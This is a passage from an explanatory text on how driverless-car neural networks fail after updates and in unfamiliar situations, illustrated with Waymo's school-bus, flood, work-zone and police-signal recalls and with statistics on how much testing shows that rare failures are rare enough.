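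A proof applies to only one set of parameters, so an engineer who cites it in a safety case has to run the verifier again after retraining, and the new result may be much worse. Even with a tiny network, checking 100 images at five minutes each can take more than eight hours for each size of change.

A developer could instead train ten networks and keep the most robust one, but Le and Cao consider this unsound. They split the 100 images into halves and checked whether the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other. The correlation was at least 97 per cent for digits but as low as 31 per cent for frost. Choosing the best network seems reasonable if the developer then tests it on fresh images, since the product will run that network and not the average of ten.

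### Why a change to a network spreads

If a programmer changes how anti-lock brakes release pressure, colleagues can search the program for everything that uses the changed lines and concentrate their tests there. An engineer can't search a neural network this way, because the same parameters help produce the output for many different inputs.

The cone detector from the earlier example, now with a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, mistakes orange jackets for cones because a jacket scores 0.6. The engineers add pictures of jackets to the data, marked as "not a cone", and retrain. The only values that fit all the data are a = 0 and b = 1, and with these the detector no longer mistakes jackets for cones. Before retraining, an orange cone half hidden by a bush, with a shape value of 0.3, scored 0.6 + 0.12 = 0.72, and the car detected it. After retraining, the same cone scores 0.3 and the car misses it, although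 the engineers didn't intend to change how the detector handles half-hidden cones.

A real network has enough parameters to learn about jackets and still detect half-hidden cones, but the training data must contain enough of those cones. Designers can also split the task among separate networks. Retraining one of the 45 ACAS Xu networks leaves the other 44 unchanged. Splitting the task gives less protection in a car, where modules use one another's outputs. An unchanged planner will act differently if the predictions it receives change.

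### How developers look for regressions

An update can cause a regression, which means it breaks something that used to work. Developers can look for regressions by running each new version through a fixed suite of simulated scenarios. They need to compare the results scenario by scenario. If the old version passes 9,900 of 10,000 and the new one passes 9,920, the update may have fixed 60 scenarios and broken 40. The suite can also miss regressions in situations that nobody thought to include.

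Replaying recorded drives tests the new version in more situations. Engineers feed it the recordings and examine each moment when it would act differently from the old version. They then simulate what would happen after each new action.

A staged release puts the new version in a few cars before the rest. This tests it in real traffic, but a small group of cars may take a long time to encounter a rare fault. In October 2025, NHTSA reported that Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. If 5 per cent of such a fleet received an update, those cars would drive 100,000 miles a week. A fault that occurs once in a million miles would take ten weeks on average to appear. After full release, it would occur about twice a week.

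### Waymo's school-bus recall

US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove past them. Waymo explains the fault in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA.

Waymo's cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. Software released on 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move off to clear the road. According to Waymo, the feature had not caused this behaviour before the update.

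Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September. The first event Waymo attributes to the fault occurred on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. On 30 October, Waymo decided to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule. It validated the fix and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The company links 12 traffic citations to the fault and reports no collisions.

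On 24 November, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, emailed Waymo to ask whether it planned a recall. Waymo decided to issue one on 2 December and filed it on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software when Waymo filed it.

The filing documents a regression after an update, but it doesn't establish that a neural network was at fault. Waymo left the field for the cause blank and named no learned component. A new or retrained network is a plausible explanation, since the company regularly retrains its models and the change concerned prediction. But the "changes to the method" could also have been in hand-written code. The remedy, as described, stops the car from putting clearing the road above its duty to wait, and engineers could do that with an ordinary rule. In December, NHTSA (2025) asked Waymo for a detailed description of every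 relevant change since March 2020, and a full answer might settle the matter.

The August release may not have caused every violation either. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six cases in Atlanta between May and 11 November, so some may have happened before the release.

### Violations after the fix

The Austin school district, which has cameras on its buses, counted 19 violations by 20 November. In a letter to Waymo that day, Austin ISD (2025) complained that five came after the company said on 5 November that updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because some cars didn't receive it until 17 November.

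Later cases are harder to dismiss. On 1 December, a Waymo passed a school bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*. That month the district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test with two cars, but more violations followed. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports a total of 24 violations by mid-January.

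At least one of these incidents had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo stopped correctly for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Correcting the car's priorities wouldn't have prevented this, since the car waited until a person gave it false information.

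Human drivers pass Austin's school buses illegally just over 7,000 times a year, so Waymo's cars account for well under 1 per cent of violations. But they are also a small part of the city's traffic, and nobody outside the company can check its claim to do better than people without knowing how often its cars meet a stopped bus. Pickford, a school police official, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". A Waymo car's behaviour changes only when its software or instructions change, which is also how the August fault had reached the whole fleet.

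On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. The agency said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Most incidents could fall in that period even if the fix sharply reduced the weekly rate, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. The total number of incidents might help show whether the rate fell, but it is marked confidential in NHTSA's public filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

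Waymo told Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, though schools close for the summer and not every violation leads to a citation. The later incidents could come from an incomplete fix, poor recognition of bus signals, mistakes by remote staff or a new regression. NHTSA intends to determine the cause.

While Waymo's school bus fix was in doubt, Austin's schools asked the company to keep its cars off the road during the hours when children travel. Waymo refused, saying that its software changes were sufficient, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports. The company was more cautious in 2026, when its software could let cars enter closed freeway construction zones. According to NHTSA, Waymo restricted freeway driving while its engineers were still developing a remedy.

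## What happens in situations the training did not cover?

A network that works well in familiar situations can still fail in an unfamiliar one, because training corrects its output only on the examples in the data. The network also produces outputs for all other inputs, often with high confidence, but nobody has checked them. Four recalls that Waymo filed in 2026 show what such failures can look like on the road, although in two of them the car had detected the danger or the instruction and still did the wrong thing.

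### High confidence far from the data

Many networks apply a function called ReLU to each weighted sum, leaving positive numbers unchanged and turning negative ones into zero. As long as no unit switches between passing on its sum and outputting zero, the network follows a straight-line formula. If an input moves steadily away from the training data, the units eventually stop switching, and the network's scores continue along straight lines indefinitely. The braking estimate went wrong in the same way when the program extended its line beyond its two examples.

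The network's confidence can rise along these lines. A classifier turns its scores into probabilities using only the gaps between them. With two classes, if one score leads by d, the probability of that class is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ). Suppose that with each step away from the training data, the score for "cone" rises by 0.3 and the score for "plastic bag" rises by 0.1:

| Steps from the data | Gap between scores | Probability of "cone" |
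|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 55% |
| 10 | 2 | 88% |
| 50 | 10 | 99.995% |

A classifier can assign high confidence to a prediction that nothing in its training data supports. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away From the Training Data* that this is normal for ReLU classifiers. If someone keeps scaling up almost any input, the classifier's confidence in one of its classes approaches 100 per cent.

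The proof concerns inputs at unlimited distance from the training data, which camera images can't reach because every pixel has a maximum brightness. But networks can also be highly confident at ordinary distances. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017) gave random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and its average confidence that the noise was some particular digit was 91 per cent. Part of the reason is that a classifier has to divide 100 per cent among the classes it was trained on, even if those are cones, bags and pedestrians and the object is a toolbox. Networks have this problem by default, but Hein and colleagues also found a way to train image networks to give low confidence far from the data.

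### Distribution shift

Distribution shift occurs when the inputs a system receives in use, taken as a whole, differ from its training data. It can raise the error rate even if the training data included every kind of scene. Suppose a network makes a mistake in 1 of 10,000 ordinary scenes and 1 of 10 work zones. If work zones make up 1 in 10,000 scenes, it makes about 1.1 mistakes per 10,000 scenes. If the cars move to roads where 1 scene in 100 is a work zone, the same network makes about 11, or ten times as many.

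Waymo changed the mix of situations its cars encounter when it opened driverless service on California freeways in November 2025, and again when it expanded its service area in Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego in August 2026, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Freeways leave less time to correct a mistake, since a car at 65 mph travels 29 metres a second.

### New objects, new combinations and changed rules

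Some scenes are unfamiliar because of an object in them. KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* describes a recall that followed 16 collisions between 2022 and 2024 with gates, chains and other obstacles, none of which injured anyone. Chains across driveways are common, but they are thin and reflect few laser pulses. Training on more recordings of chains should help with this kind of failure.

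Other scenes combine familiar objects in unfamiliar ways. In February 2024, Waymo recalled 444 cars after two minor collisions in Arizona because its software could mispredict the movement of a towed vehicle. Waymo said the vehicle was a pickup truck facing backwards and angled across two lanes. Pickups are common in the training data, but they nearly always move in the direction they face. Engineers can't collect every combination in advance, because the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of objects.

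A scene can also look ordinary while the rules have changed. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* describes the "traffic break", in which a California Highway Patrol car turns on its lights and zigzags slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Drivers can normally overtake a slow car in an open lane, but not during a traffic break. On 6 November 2026, a Waymo in San Francisco tried to pass one of these patrol cars. Hogan was also confused on first meeting a traffic break, but slowed down, reasoning that a police officer swerving with lights on probably didn't want to be passed. A person can make that inference without ever having seen a traffic break, by using what they already know about police officers.

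### Waymo's four recalls

| Recall | What the car detected | What it did | Harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floodwater (26E026) | Water that might be impassable | Slowed, then drove in | Car was empty; risk of losing control | Limits on where and when cars drive; final fix pending in May |
| Freeway work zones (26E035) | Missed some closures or gave other hazards priority | Drove in at speed, 13 times | No collision described | Software update in June |
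| Closed freeway lanes (26E086) | Misread closures marked by cones or vehicles | Entered and kept driving, 11 times | No collisions or injuries | Freeway driving stopped; final fix pending |
| Police hand signals (26E087) | An officer's signal to stop, until traffic hid the officer | Stopped, then moved off | One collision | Software update completed in November |

The filings for the first two recalls record how the whole system behaved in conditions its designers hadn't handled properly. Like the school-bus filing, they give no cause, so they don't establish that the training data lacked such scenes or that a learned component was at fault.

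### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded section of road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) says the car detected potentially impassable water but continued at reduced speed. Better water recognition alone would not have stopped the car from continuing.

Slowing down is the right response to a puddle, but a car should not drive into a flood at any speed. Cameras show the water's surface but not its depth, so the system may have been unable to distinguish between the two. If so, it should have compared the consequences. Stopping for a puddle delays a passenger by a few minutes, while driving into deep water can kill someone, so the car should stop even if deep water is fairly unlikely. Driving in slowly does little to prevent the worse outcome.

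That same day, Waymo applied an interim remedy to all 3,791 affected vehicles. It used weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. A letter from the regulator, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), shows that the final remedy was still in development on 11 May.

Keeping cars away from floods is sensible, but it requires predicting where the floods will be. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. The April limits apparently did not keep the cars away from every flood.

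### Freeway work zones and closed lanes

In Phoenix, six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway work zones, one on 11 April and five on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes beside them, on a part of the freeway where people were working.

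NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two explanations for the May events, and either or both may apply to a given car. The software failed to recognise the construction zone, or it put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. Giving those hazards priority is sensible in other situations. For example, moving into an empty lane is a good way to avoid debris, but not when the lane has been cleared for a crew working in it.

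In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade described a ride in May in which the car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights, and police chased it. The car eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

Waymo stopped freeway driving again and decided on a recall on 8 June. The new software recognises work zones better and ranks them above other freeway hazards. It also slows the car when it detects a possible work zone, which gives some protection even when recognition is uncertain. Waymo began installing the update on 16 June and resumed freeway driving from 25 June.

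Cars also began entering closed lanes again. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* adds that the cars had misread closures marked by cones, patrol vehicles or construction vehicles, and could continue at high speed after entering them. Waymo had tightened its limits on 6 November, so the three cars on 9 November entered coned-off work zones despite the June software and the new limits. It added more restrictions on 10 and 11 November.

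The June update clearly didn't remove the problem, and these numbers don't show whether it reduced the risk. There were 13 events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November, but Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and expanded its service area in August. If the cars passed five times as many closures in the autumn, the update helped a great deal.

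### Police hand signals

On 8 May 2026, a police officer directing traffic at an intersection signalled a Waymo to stop, and it stopped at the line. According to TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car. When the intersection looked clear, the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

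According to Tiền Phong, Waymo's analysis found that the software didn't keep the officer's instruction in force while the officer was out of sight. Driving systems routinely track a pedestrian who walks behind a van by estimating where the pedestrian should reappear. Remembering an order is different because the order still applies when the system has no current observation to support it. The order must also expire at some point, because a car that kept waiting after the officer had left would block the intersection.

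Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) appears to describe the same collision. It lists no injuries, although both vehicles needed towing, and names the Austin police as the investigating agency. Waymo marked the car as within its operating domain. If this is the right report, Waymo had approved its cars for a place where the rules could change in a way the software didn't fully handle.

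The fix took six months to reach the whole fleet. Waymo began sending out the update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo has not linked any other collision to this fault.

### California's freeway ban

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo from operating or testing them on any freeway in the state. The department cited three cars that entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, and the attempt to pass the traffic break the next day. It called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in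 its other markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but kept testing on freeways outside California with a trained specialist behind the wheel.

The ban has no end date. The DMV will review it once Waymo supplies evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. As of 30 November, Waymo was still working on a remedy for closed lanes, and its freeway service remained suspended. Its cars continue to drive on city streets.

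Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and pointed out that the recent encounters on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026). An analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) also found that the company's crash rate per million miles is falling.

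Neither point is a strong argument against the ban. Even if one incursion in five led to a collision, the chance of eleven in a row without one would be about 9 per cent, and the true margin of safety is even less certain because several of the cars entered on the same day. The falling crash rate mostly reflects ordinary driving, and Waymo's published comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. A company can have an excellent average record and still have a serious problem with a situation that makes up a tiny share of its miles. The DMV's order is also fairly narrow, since it removes only the roads where the problem occurred from the service.

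### Correlated failure

Of the 24 freeway events in the two recalls, at least 15 happened on three days. Five cars drove past closure signs on 19 April, seven drove between cones on 18 May and three entered work zones on 9 November. Errors cluster because the cars share much the same software, so if one car mishandles a closure, the next can make the same mistake.

Suppose 100 cars pass a closure and each driver has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misreading it. If human drivers make their mistakes independently, the chance that seven or more of them enter the same closure is about 1 in 70 billion. If all 100 cars instead share a network that misreads 1 closure in 1,000, the average is still one mistake for every ten closures, but the mistakes happen a hundred at a time, after a long period with none, rather than one at a time.

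Real traffic lies between these extremes. Human errors aren't fully independent, because fog or a badly placed sign can mislead many drivers, and some will follow the car in front. Waymo's cars don't behave identically, since each one arrives in different traffic and at a different angle. But people vary in experience and attention, so a closure that confuses one driver is usually clear to the next. If a driver enters the closed area, the others can see that something is wrong.

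When failures cluster, the consequences are worse than the average failure rate suggests. A work crew may be able to deal with one stray car but not with seven. Emergency services face a similar problem when many cars stop at once, as Waymo's did during a San Francisco blackout. Sending a second car to help adds little safety if it runs the same software that just failed.

A fleet operator can limit the damage by warning every car as soon as one gets into trouble, but the warning has to come quickly. In the Arizona towing case, a second Waymo hit the same pickup truck a few minutes after the first, while the tow truck was still driving. A rule that automatically closed a stretch of road to the fleet after one unexplained incursion would cause some detours, but it might have kept out several of the seven cars on 18 May.

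### Can reasoning models handle rare scenes?

Some developers argue that newer models are closing this gap. A network trained only on driving may have seen very few floods, but a vision-language model has also learned from a huge amount of text and images about floods, police officers and roadworks. This broader training data may cover scenes that would require extrapolation from driving data alone. The argument is plausible, especially for the flood and hand-signal cases, in which the cars detected what mattered but responded badly to its meaning.

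Tests on rare scenes give it some support. In 2025 Waymo released 4,021 short recordings of situations that each occur in less than 0.03 per cent of driving, including construction zones, road debris and special vehicles. A model receives the scene and proposes a path for the next five seconds. The path is scored on a scale up to 10, based on how human raters judged several possible paths. *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) describes the model that won that year's contest, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. It scored 7.99 on the final test. An earlier version scored 8.12 on a separate set of scenes, almost the same score as the path Waymo's expert driver took.

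This is impressive for a fairly small model, but the test is open loop, so it can't show whether small errors would build up on the way through a work zone.

Nvidia tested Alpamayo-R1, the model that writes out its reasoning, against a version that only produced a path, which isolates the effect of reasoning. In results published in October 2025, reasoning improved planning accuracy by up to 12 per cent on difficult cases. In closed-loop simulation, the reasoning model left the road 35 per cent less often and had 25 per cent fewer close encounters with other road users. These gains are useful, but most of the departures from the road and close encounters remained.

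A model's written explanation can also be misleading. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 vision-language models on about 20,000 driving questions, with clear images, damaged images and no images. The models often gave plausible answers even when the image was missing, apparently by relying on the wording of the question and on what is usually true of roads. This is particularly dangerous in an unusual scene. General-purpose models have improved greatly since that study, so its scores are out of date, but engineers still need to check that a model's explanation depends on the camera image.

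### Generated scenes

The other proposed remedy is to generate rare scenes by computer and train on them. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2025), from researchers at Apple, describes a driving network trained entirely in simulation, over 1.6 billion kilometres and without any recordings of human driving. It then averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. However, the simulator gave the network the positions of roads and vehicles directly, so the result provides little evidence about whether this training helps a system recognise a half-finished row of cones through a camera.

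Newer generators produce the sensor data as well. In December 2025, the British company Wayve announced GAIA-3, a model with 15 billion parameters. It can show what the cameras on a recorded drive would have captured if the car had followed another path. Engineers can use this to turn a near miss into a more dangerous test. In February 2026, Waymo presented a model that generates matching camera and laser data. Its examples included a tornado, an elephant and a flooded street.

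Two months later, the car in San Antonio drove into the water. Waymo hasn't said whether that car's software had trained on generated floods, so the incident doesn't prove they are useless. But it shows that being able to generate a scene isn't enough. Engineers also have to think of the scene, decide what the right response is, reward it during training and confirm that the car does the same thing on the road. A generator can turn one flood into 10,000 with different depths and lighting, which makes it very good for preventing repeats of a known failure. It helps less with a traffic break if nobody has thought to ask for one.

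In December 2025, Waymo had also described a component based on Google's Gemini model and intended for rare and complex scenes. So the company with the most driverless experience in the US was already working on both remedies before its cars entered closed lanes in the autumn of 2026. Reasoning models and generated scenes probably do make such failures rarer, but the public evidence doesn't show that they have solved the problem. Waymo could provide a much better test by publishing how many closures its cars pass correctly for each one they enter, before and after every update.

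## How much testing would show that rare failures are rare enough?

A clean record can only put an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit falls slowly as the record grows. Suppose Waymo reported that its cars had passed 300 lane closures in a row without entering any. Cars that enter 1 closure in 200 would still have about a 22 per cent chance of such a run. Developers can collect enough miles to judge how often their cars injure people, and they are getting close for deaths, but they can't realistically collect enough to verify the failure rates that aviation requires.

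### The rule of three

If a car enters each closure with probability p, and one closure doesn't affect the next, the chance of passing n in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers usually rule out any failure rate that would give such a clean run less than a 5 per cent chance. The borderline rate satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

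p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 closures without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 in 300, or 1 in 100. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 closures are too few to show that. The same rule works for miles or hours.

Each failure during the test raises the limit. The 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 7.8 after three.

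### Road deaths

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research organisation RAND, used this reasoning to estimate how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. People were dying on US roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. That would take a hundred test cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Injuries are about 70 times as common, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the fleet's injury rate was no higher.

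At the time, 275 million miles seemed out of reach, because Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had driven only about 1.3 million miles in six years. In the first half of 2026, Waymo's cars drove that far every two or three days, and by the end of June they had driven a total of 271.3 million rider-only miles. The US death rate has also risen slightly. It was 1.12 deaths per 100 million miles in 2015, according to later testimony from RAND, and about 1.19 in 2024, when 39,345 people died over 3.3 trillion miles. At the 2024 rate, the requirement falls to about 250 million miles, which Waymo has passed.

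But the requirement assumes no deaths, and at least three people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. The first death was in San Francisco on 19 January 2025, a date given in *waymo (AV) accident statistics*, a page by the law firm Hastings and Hastings. This was the crash in which a speeding driver hit a line of cars at a red light. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car, because the automated car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had a safety driver at the wheel.

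The second death was also in Tempe, in September 2025. A Waymo was entering a parking lot when a motorcycle hit it from behind, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). Another car then struck the rider and drove off, according to Waymo's crash report, reproduced by Platform Aeronaut. The Waymo was empty and driving itself. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

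| Deaths during the test | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.19 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million |
| 1 | 400 million |
| 2 | 530 million |
| 3 | 650 million |

The San Francisco and Tempe deaths fall within the 271.3 million miles, giving a rate of 0.74 deaths per 100 million miles, which is lower than the national rate. However, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 0.09 to 2.7, so the true rate could be less than a tenth of the national rate or more than twice the national rate. The comparison is also a little unfair to Waymo, because the national figure counts deaths rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes.

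None of the three crashes appears to have started with a mistake by the Waymo. Leaving them out would mean also removing from the national rate everyone who died because of somebody else's driving. If that halved the human rate, the distance that must be driven without a death would double to 500 million miles.

Estimating the death rate precisely takes much longer than setting a limit on it. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet as safe as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles before its death rate could be measured to within 20 per cent, because that precision requires about 96 deaths. At Waymo's pace in early 2026, this would take more than 40 years. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) compares estimates of the miles needed to prove different degrees of improvement: 5 billion from RAND, 5 billion from Volvo and 30 billion from Mobileye. According to the paper, all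 three used the bell-shaped normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. With two deaths, for instance, the usual approximation based on it gives a range that extends below zero.

### What the total mileage leaves out

Different versions of Waymo's software drove the 271.3 million miles. Waymo pools all of them in most of its safety research, because splitting the miles by version would leave too few in each group. It notes that researchers also pool versions when they study automatic emergency braking, and often combine several manufacturers' systems. The oldest versions of Waymo's software have little effect on the pooled results because the fleet has grown so fast. Waymo's yearly mileage in Phoenix rose from 74,000 in 2020 to 20.9 million in 2024, according to IIHS, and more than four-fifths of the 271.3 million miles date from after 2024.

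Pooling is reasonable for judging the company's record, but it provides little evidence about the software now on the road. Suppose Waymo replaced its software every two months. Each version would drive about 34 million miles, and even if no one died, the upper limit on its death rate would be 8.8 per 100 million miles, seven times the national rate. A bad update could therefore be much more dangerous than earlier versions without showing up in the death count.

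The miles also come from five metropolitan areas, whereas the national death rate covers every kind of road and weather. Kalra and Paddock used the national figure because they were considering cars that could drive anywhere. A developer that adds freeways needs a separate test, and probably a longer one. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) cites an estimate that demonstrating an improvement on a freeway with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres would take about 6.6 billion kilometres, or 4.1 billion miles.

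Mileage also can't establish a failure rate without a count of failures. Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million miles without a driver. But according to Understanding AI, the Chinese government releases no public crash data, so outsiders can't calculate a failure rate for those miles.

### One failure in a billion hours

Showing that a system meets aviation's target for a catastrophic failure condition, 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, requires 3 billion hours of testing without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying around the clock would need about 340 years to log those hours. Computer scientists made this argument about flight software in the early 1990s, and it applies equally to neural networks.

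The target for driving is much less strict. At 25 mph, 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles is about 3 deaths per 10 million hours, or 300 times the aviation figure. This is why a large robotaxi fleet can come close to driving enough miles to test its death rate, while an aircraft manufacturer can't fly enough hours to show that it meets its target.

Running many copies of the system at once would shorten the test. A million simulated aircraft could fly 3 billion hours in about four months. But the result would hold only for the conditions in the simulator. If a dangerous combination of weather and sensor faults occurs once in 100 million hours of real flight, and the simulator leaves it out, the system could complete the test without a failure and still have a real failure rate ten times the target.

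Past success also gives less assurance than people tend to expect. If engineers start with no idea of the failure rate and treat all rates as equally likely, a system that has run 10,000 hours without failing has only a 50% chance of running another 10,000 without a failure.

Designers can make testing useful by setting a less strict failure target for the learned component. Durand and colleagues' landing example allows one missed runway in 10,000 approaches. Showing that the network meets this target takes about 30,000 approaches without a miss, which is a realistic number. The rest of the safety argument then has to rely on the conventional systems that check the network's output.

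### Averages that hide a dangerous situation

A fleet's crash rate is an average over all the situations it encounters:

overall rate = sum of (share of miles in a situation × crash rate in that situation).

Take an invented fleet that has 0.6 crashes per million miles in 99.99 per cent of its driving. In the other 0.01 per cent, perhaps in work zones at night, it has 1,000 per million:

0.9999 × 0.6 + 0.0001 × 1,000 ≈ 0.7 crashes per million miles.

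If human drivers average 4 crashes per million miles, the fleet crashes more than 82 per cent less often overall. Yet in those work zones it crashes once every 1,000 miles, or 250 times as often as the average human driver. The overall figure is the better guide to how many people the fleet will hurt, but the work-zone figure matters more to the people who work on the road at night.

Whether analysts would notice the problem with work zones depends on how many miles the fleet drives. Over 10 million miles, the fleet would have about seven crashes, including one in a work zone, which nobody could distinguish from bad luck. Over 271 million miles, about 27 of its 190 crashes would be in work zones. Analysts would notice that if they sorted the crashes by situation, but not if they looked only at the overall rate.

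One way to sort crashes is to read the reports on them. Understanding AI examined 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in another 24, someone else ran into it in some other way. The reports, which Waymo wrote, contained few clear mistakes by the cars, and most of those involved stopping in the wrong place or for too long.

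The most dramatic of these happened in October 2025. A routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't approved for freeways onto US 101 in San Francisco, where it stopped in the right lane just after an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got around it. A fifth swerved into a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet to the road below. No vehicle touched the Waymo, so the crash doesn't count in the company's comparison with human drivers. A system can therefore have a dangerous weakness that doesn't add to its developer's published crash rate.

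### Confirming a fix

After a recall, the number of times the car meets the situation it used to mishandle matters far more than its total mileage. To show that a car illegally passes fewer than 1 in 1,000 stopped school buses, a developer needs about 3,000 encounters without a violation. If one violation occurs, the number rises to about 4,700.

Showing that a fix helped takes far less testing than showing that failures are rare enough. If the old software illegally passed 1 in 50 stopped buses, then 150 encounters without a violation are good evidence of improvement. But a partial improvement may not be enough. A fleet that meets 5,000 stopped buses a week and illegally passes 1 in 1,000 would still commit five violations a week.

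The Austin school district lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test. If each of the two cars had met a stopped bus every two minutes, there would have been 240 encounters, and even with no violations, the test would have ruled out only violation rates above 1 in 80. A test that short can reveal a gross fault or help engineers collect data, but it can't show that the problem is gone.

The encounters also have to be independent. If 3,000 cars with the same software pass the same well-marked closure in one night, that is closer to one test than to 3,000. Developers need closures with different layouts, lighting and traffic. They have to consider whether a later software update has undone the fix, in which case the earlier encounters provide little evidence about the current software.

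### Scenario-based testing

Rare situations take so many miles to encounter that developers create them deliberately, on a test track or in a simulator. Suppose another car cuts in less than 5 metres ahead once every 100,000 miles. A fleet would have to drive 100 million miles to meet 1,000 such cut-ins, while a simulator can run them in an afternoon. If the tested car crashes in 2 of the 1,000, cut-ins add

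1/100,000 × 2/1,000 = 1 crash per 50 million miles.

Engineers can estimate the overall crash rate without driving the miles by repeating this calculation for every kind of situation and adding up the results. The estimate depends on how well they know how often each situation occurs, and any situation they leave out adds nothing to the total.

Other tests search for failures instead of estimating how common they are. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested the planning software in Baidu's Apollo this way. The researchers identified 80 possible transitions between the planner's driving modes, such as from following a lane to turning at a traffic light, and combined those they could simulate with 32 types of behaviour by other vehicles. A program then altered the other vehicles' movements, kept the most dangerous versions and altered those again. It recorded a failure whenever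 the car collided, got stuck or didn't complete its route.

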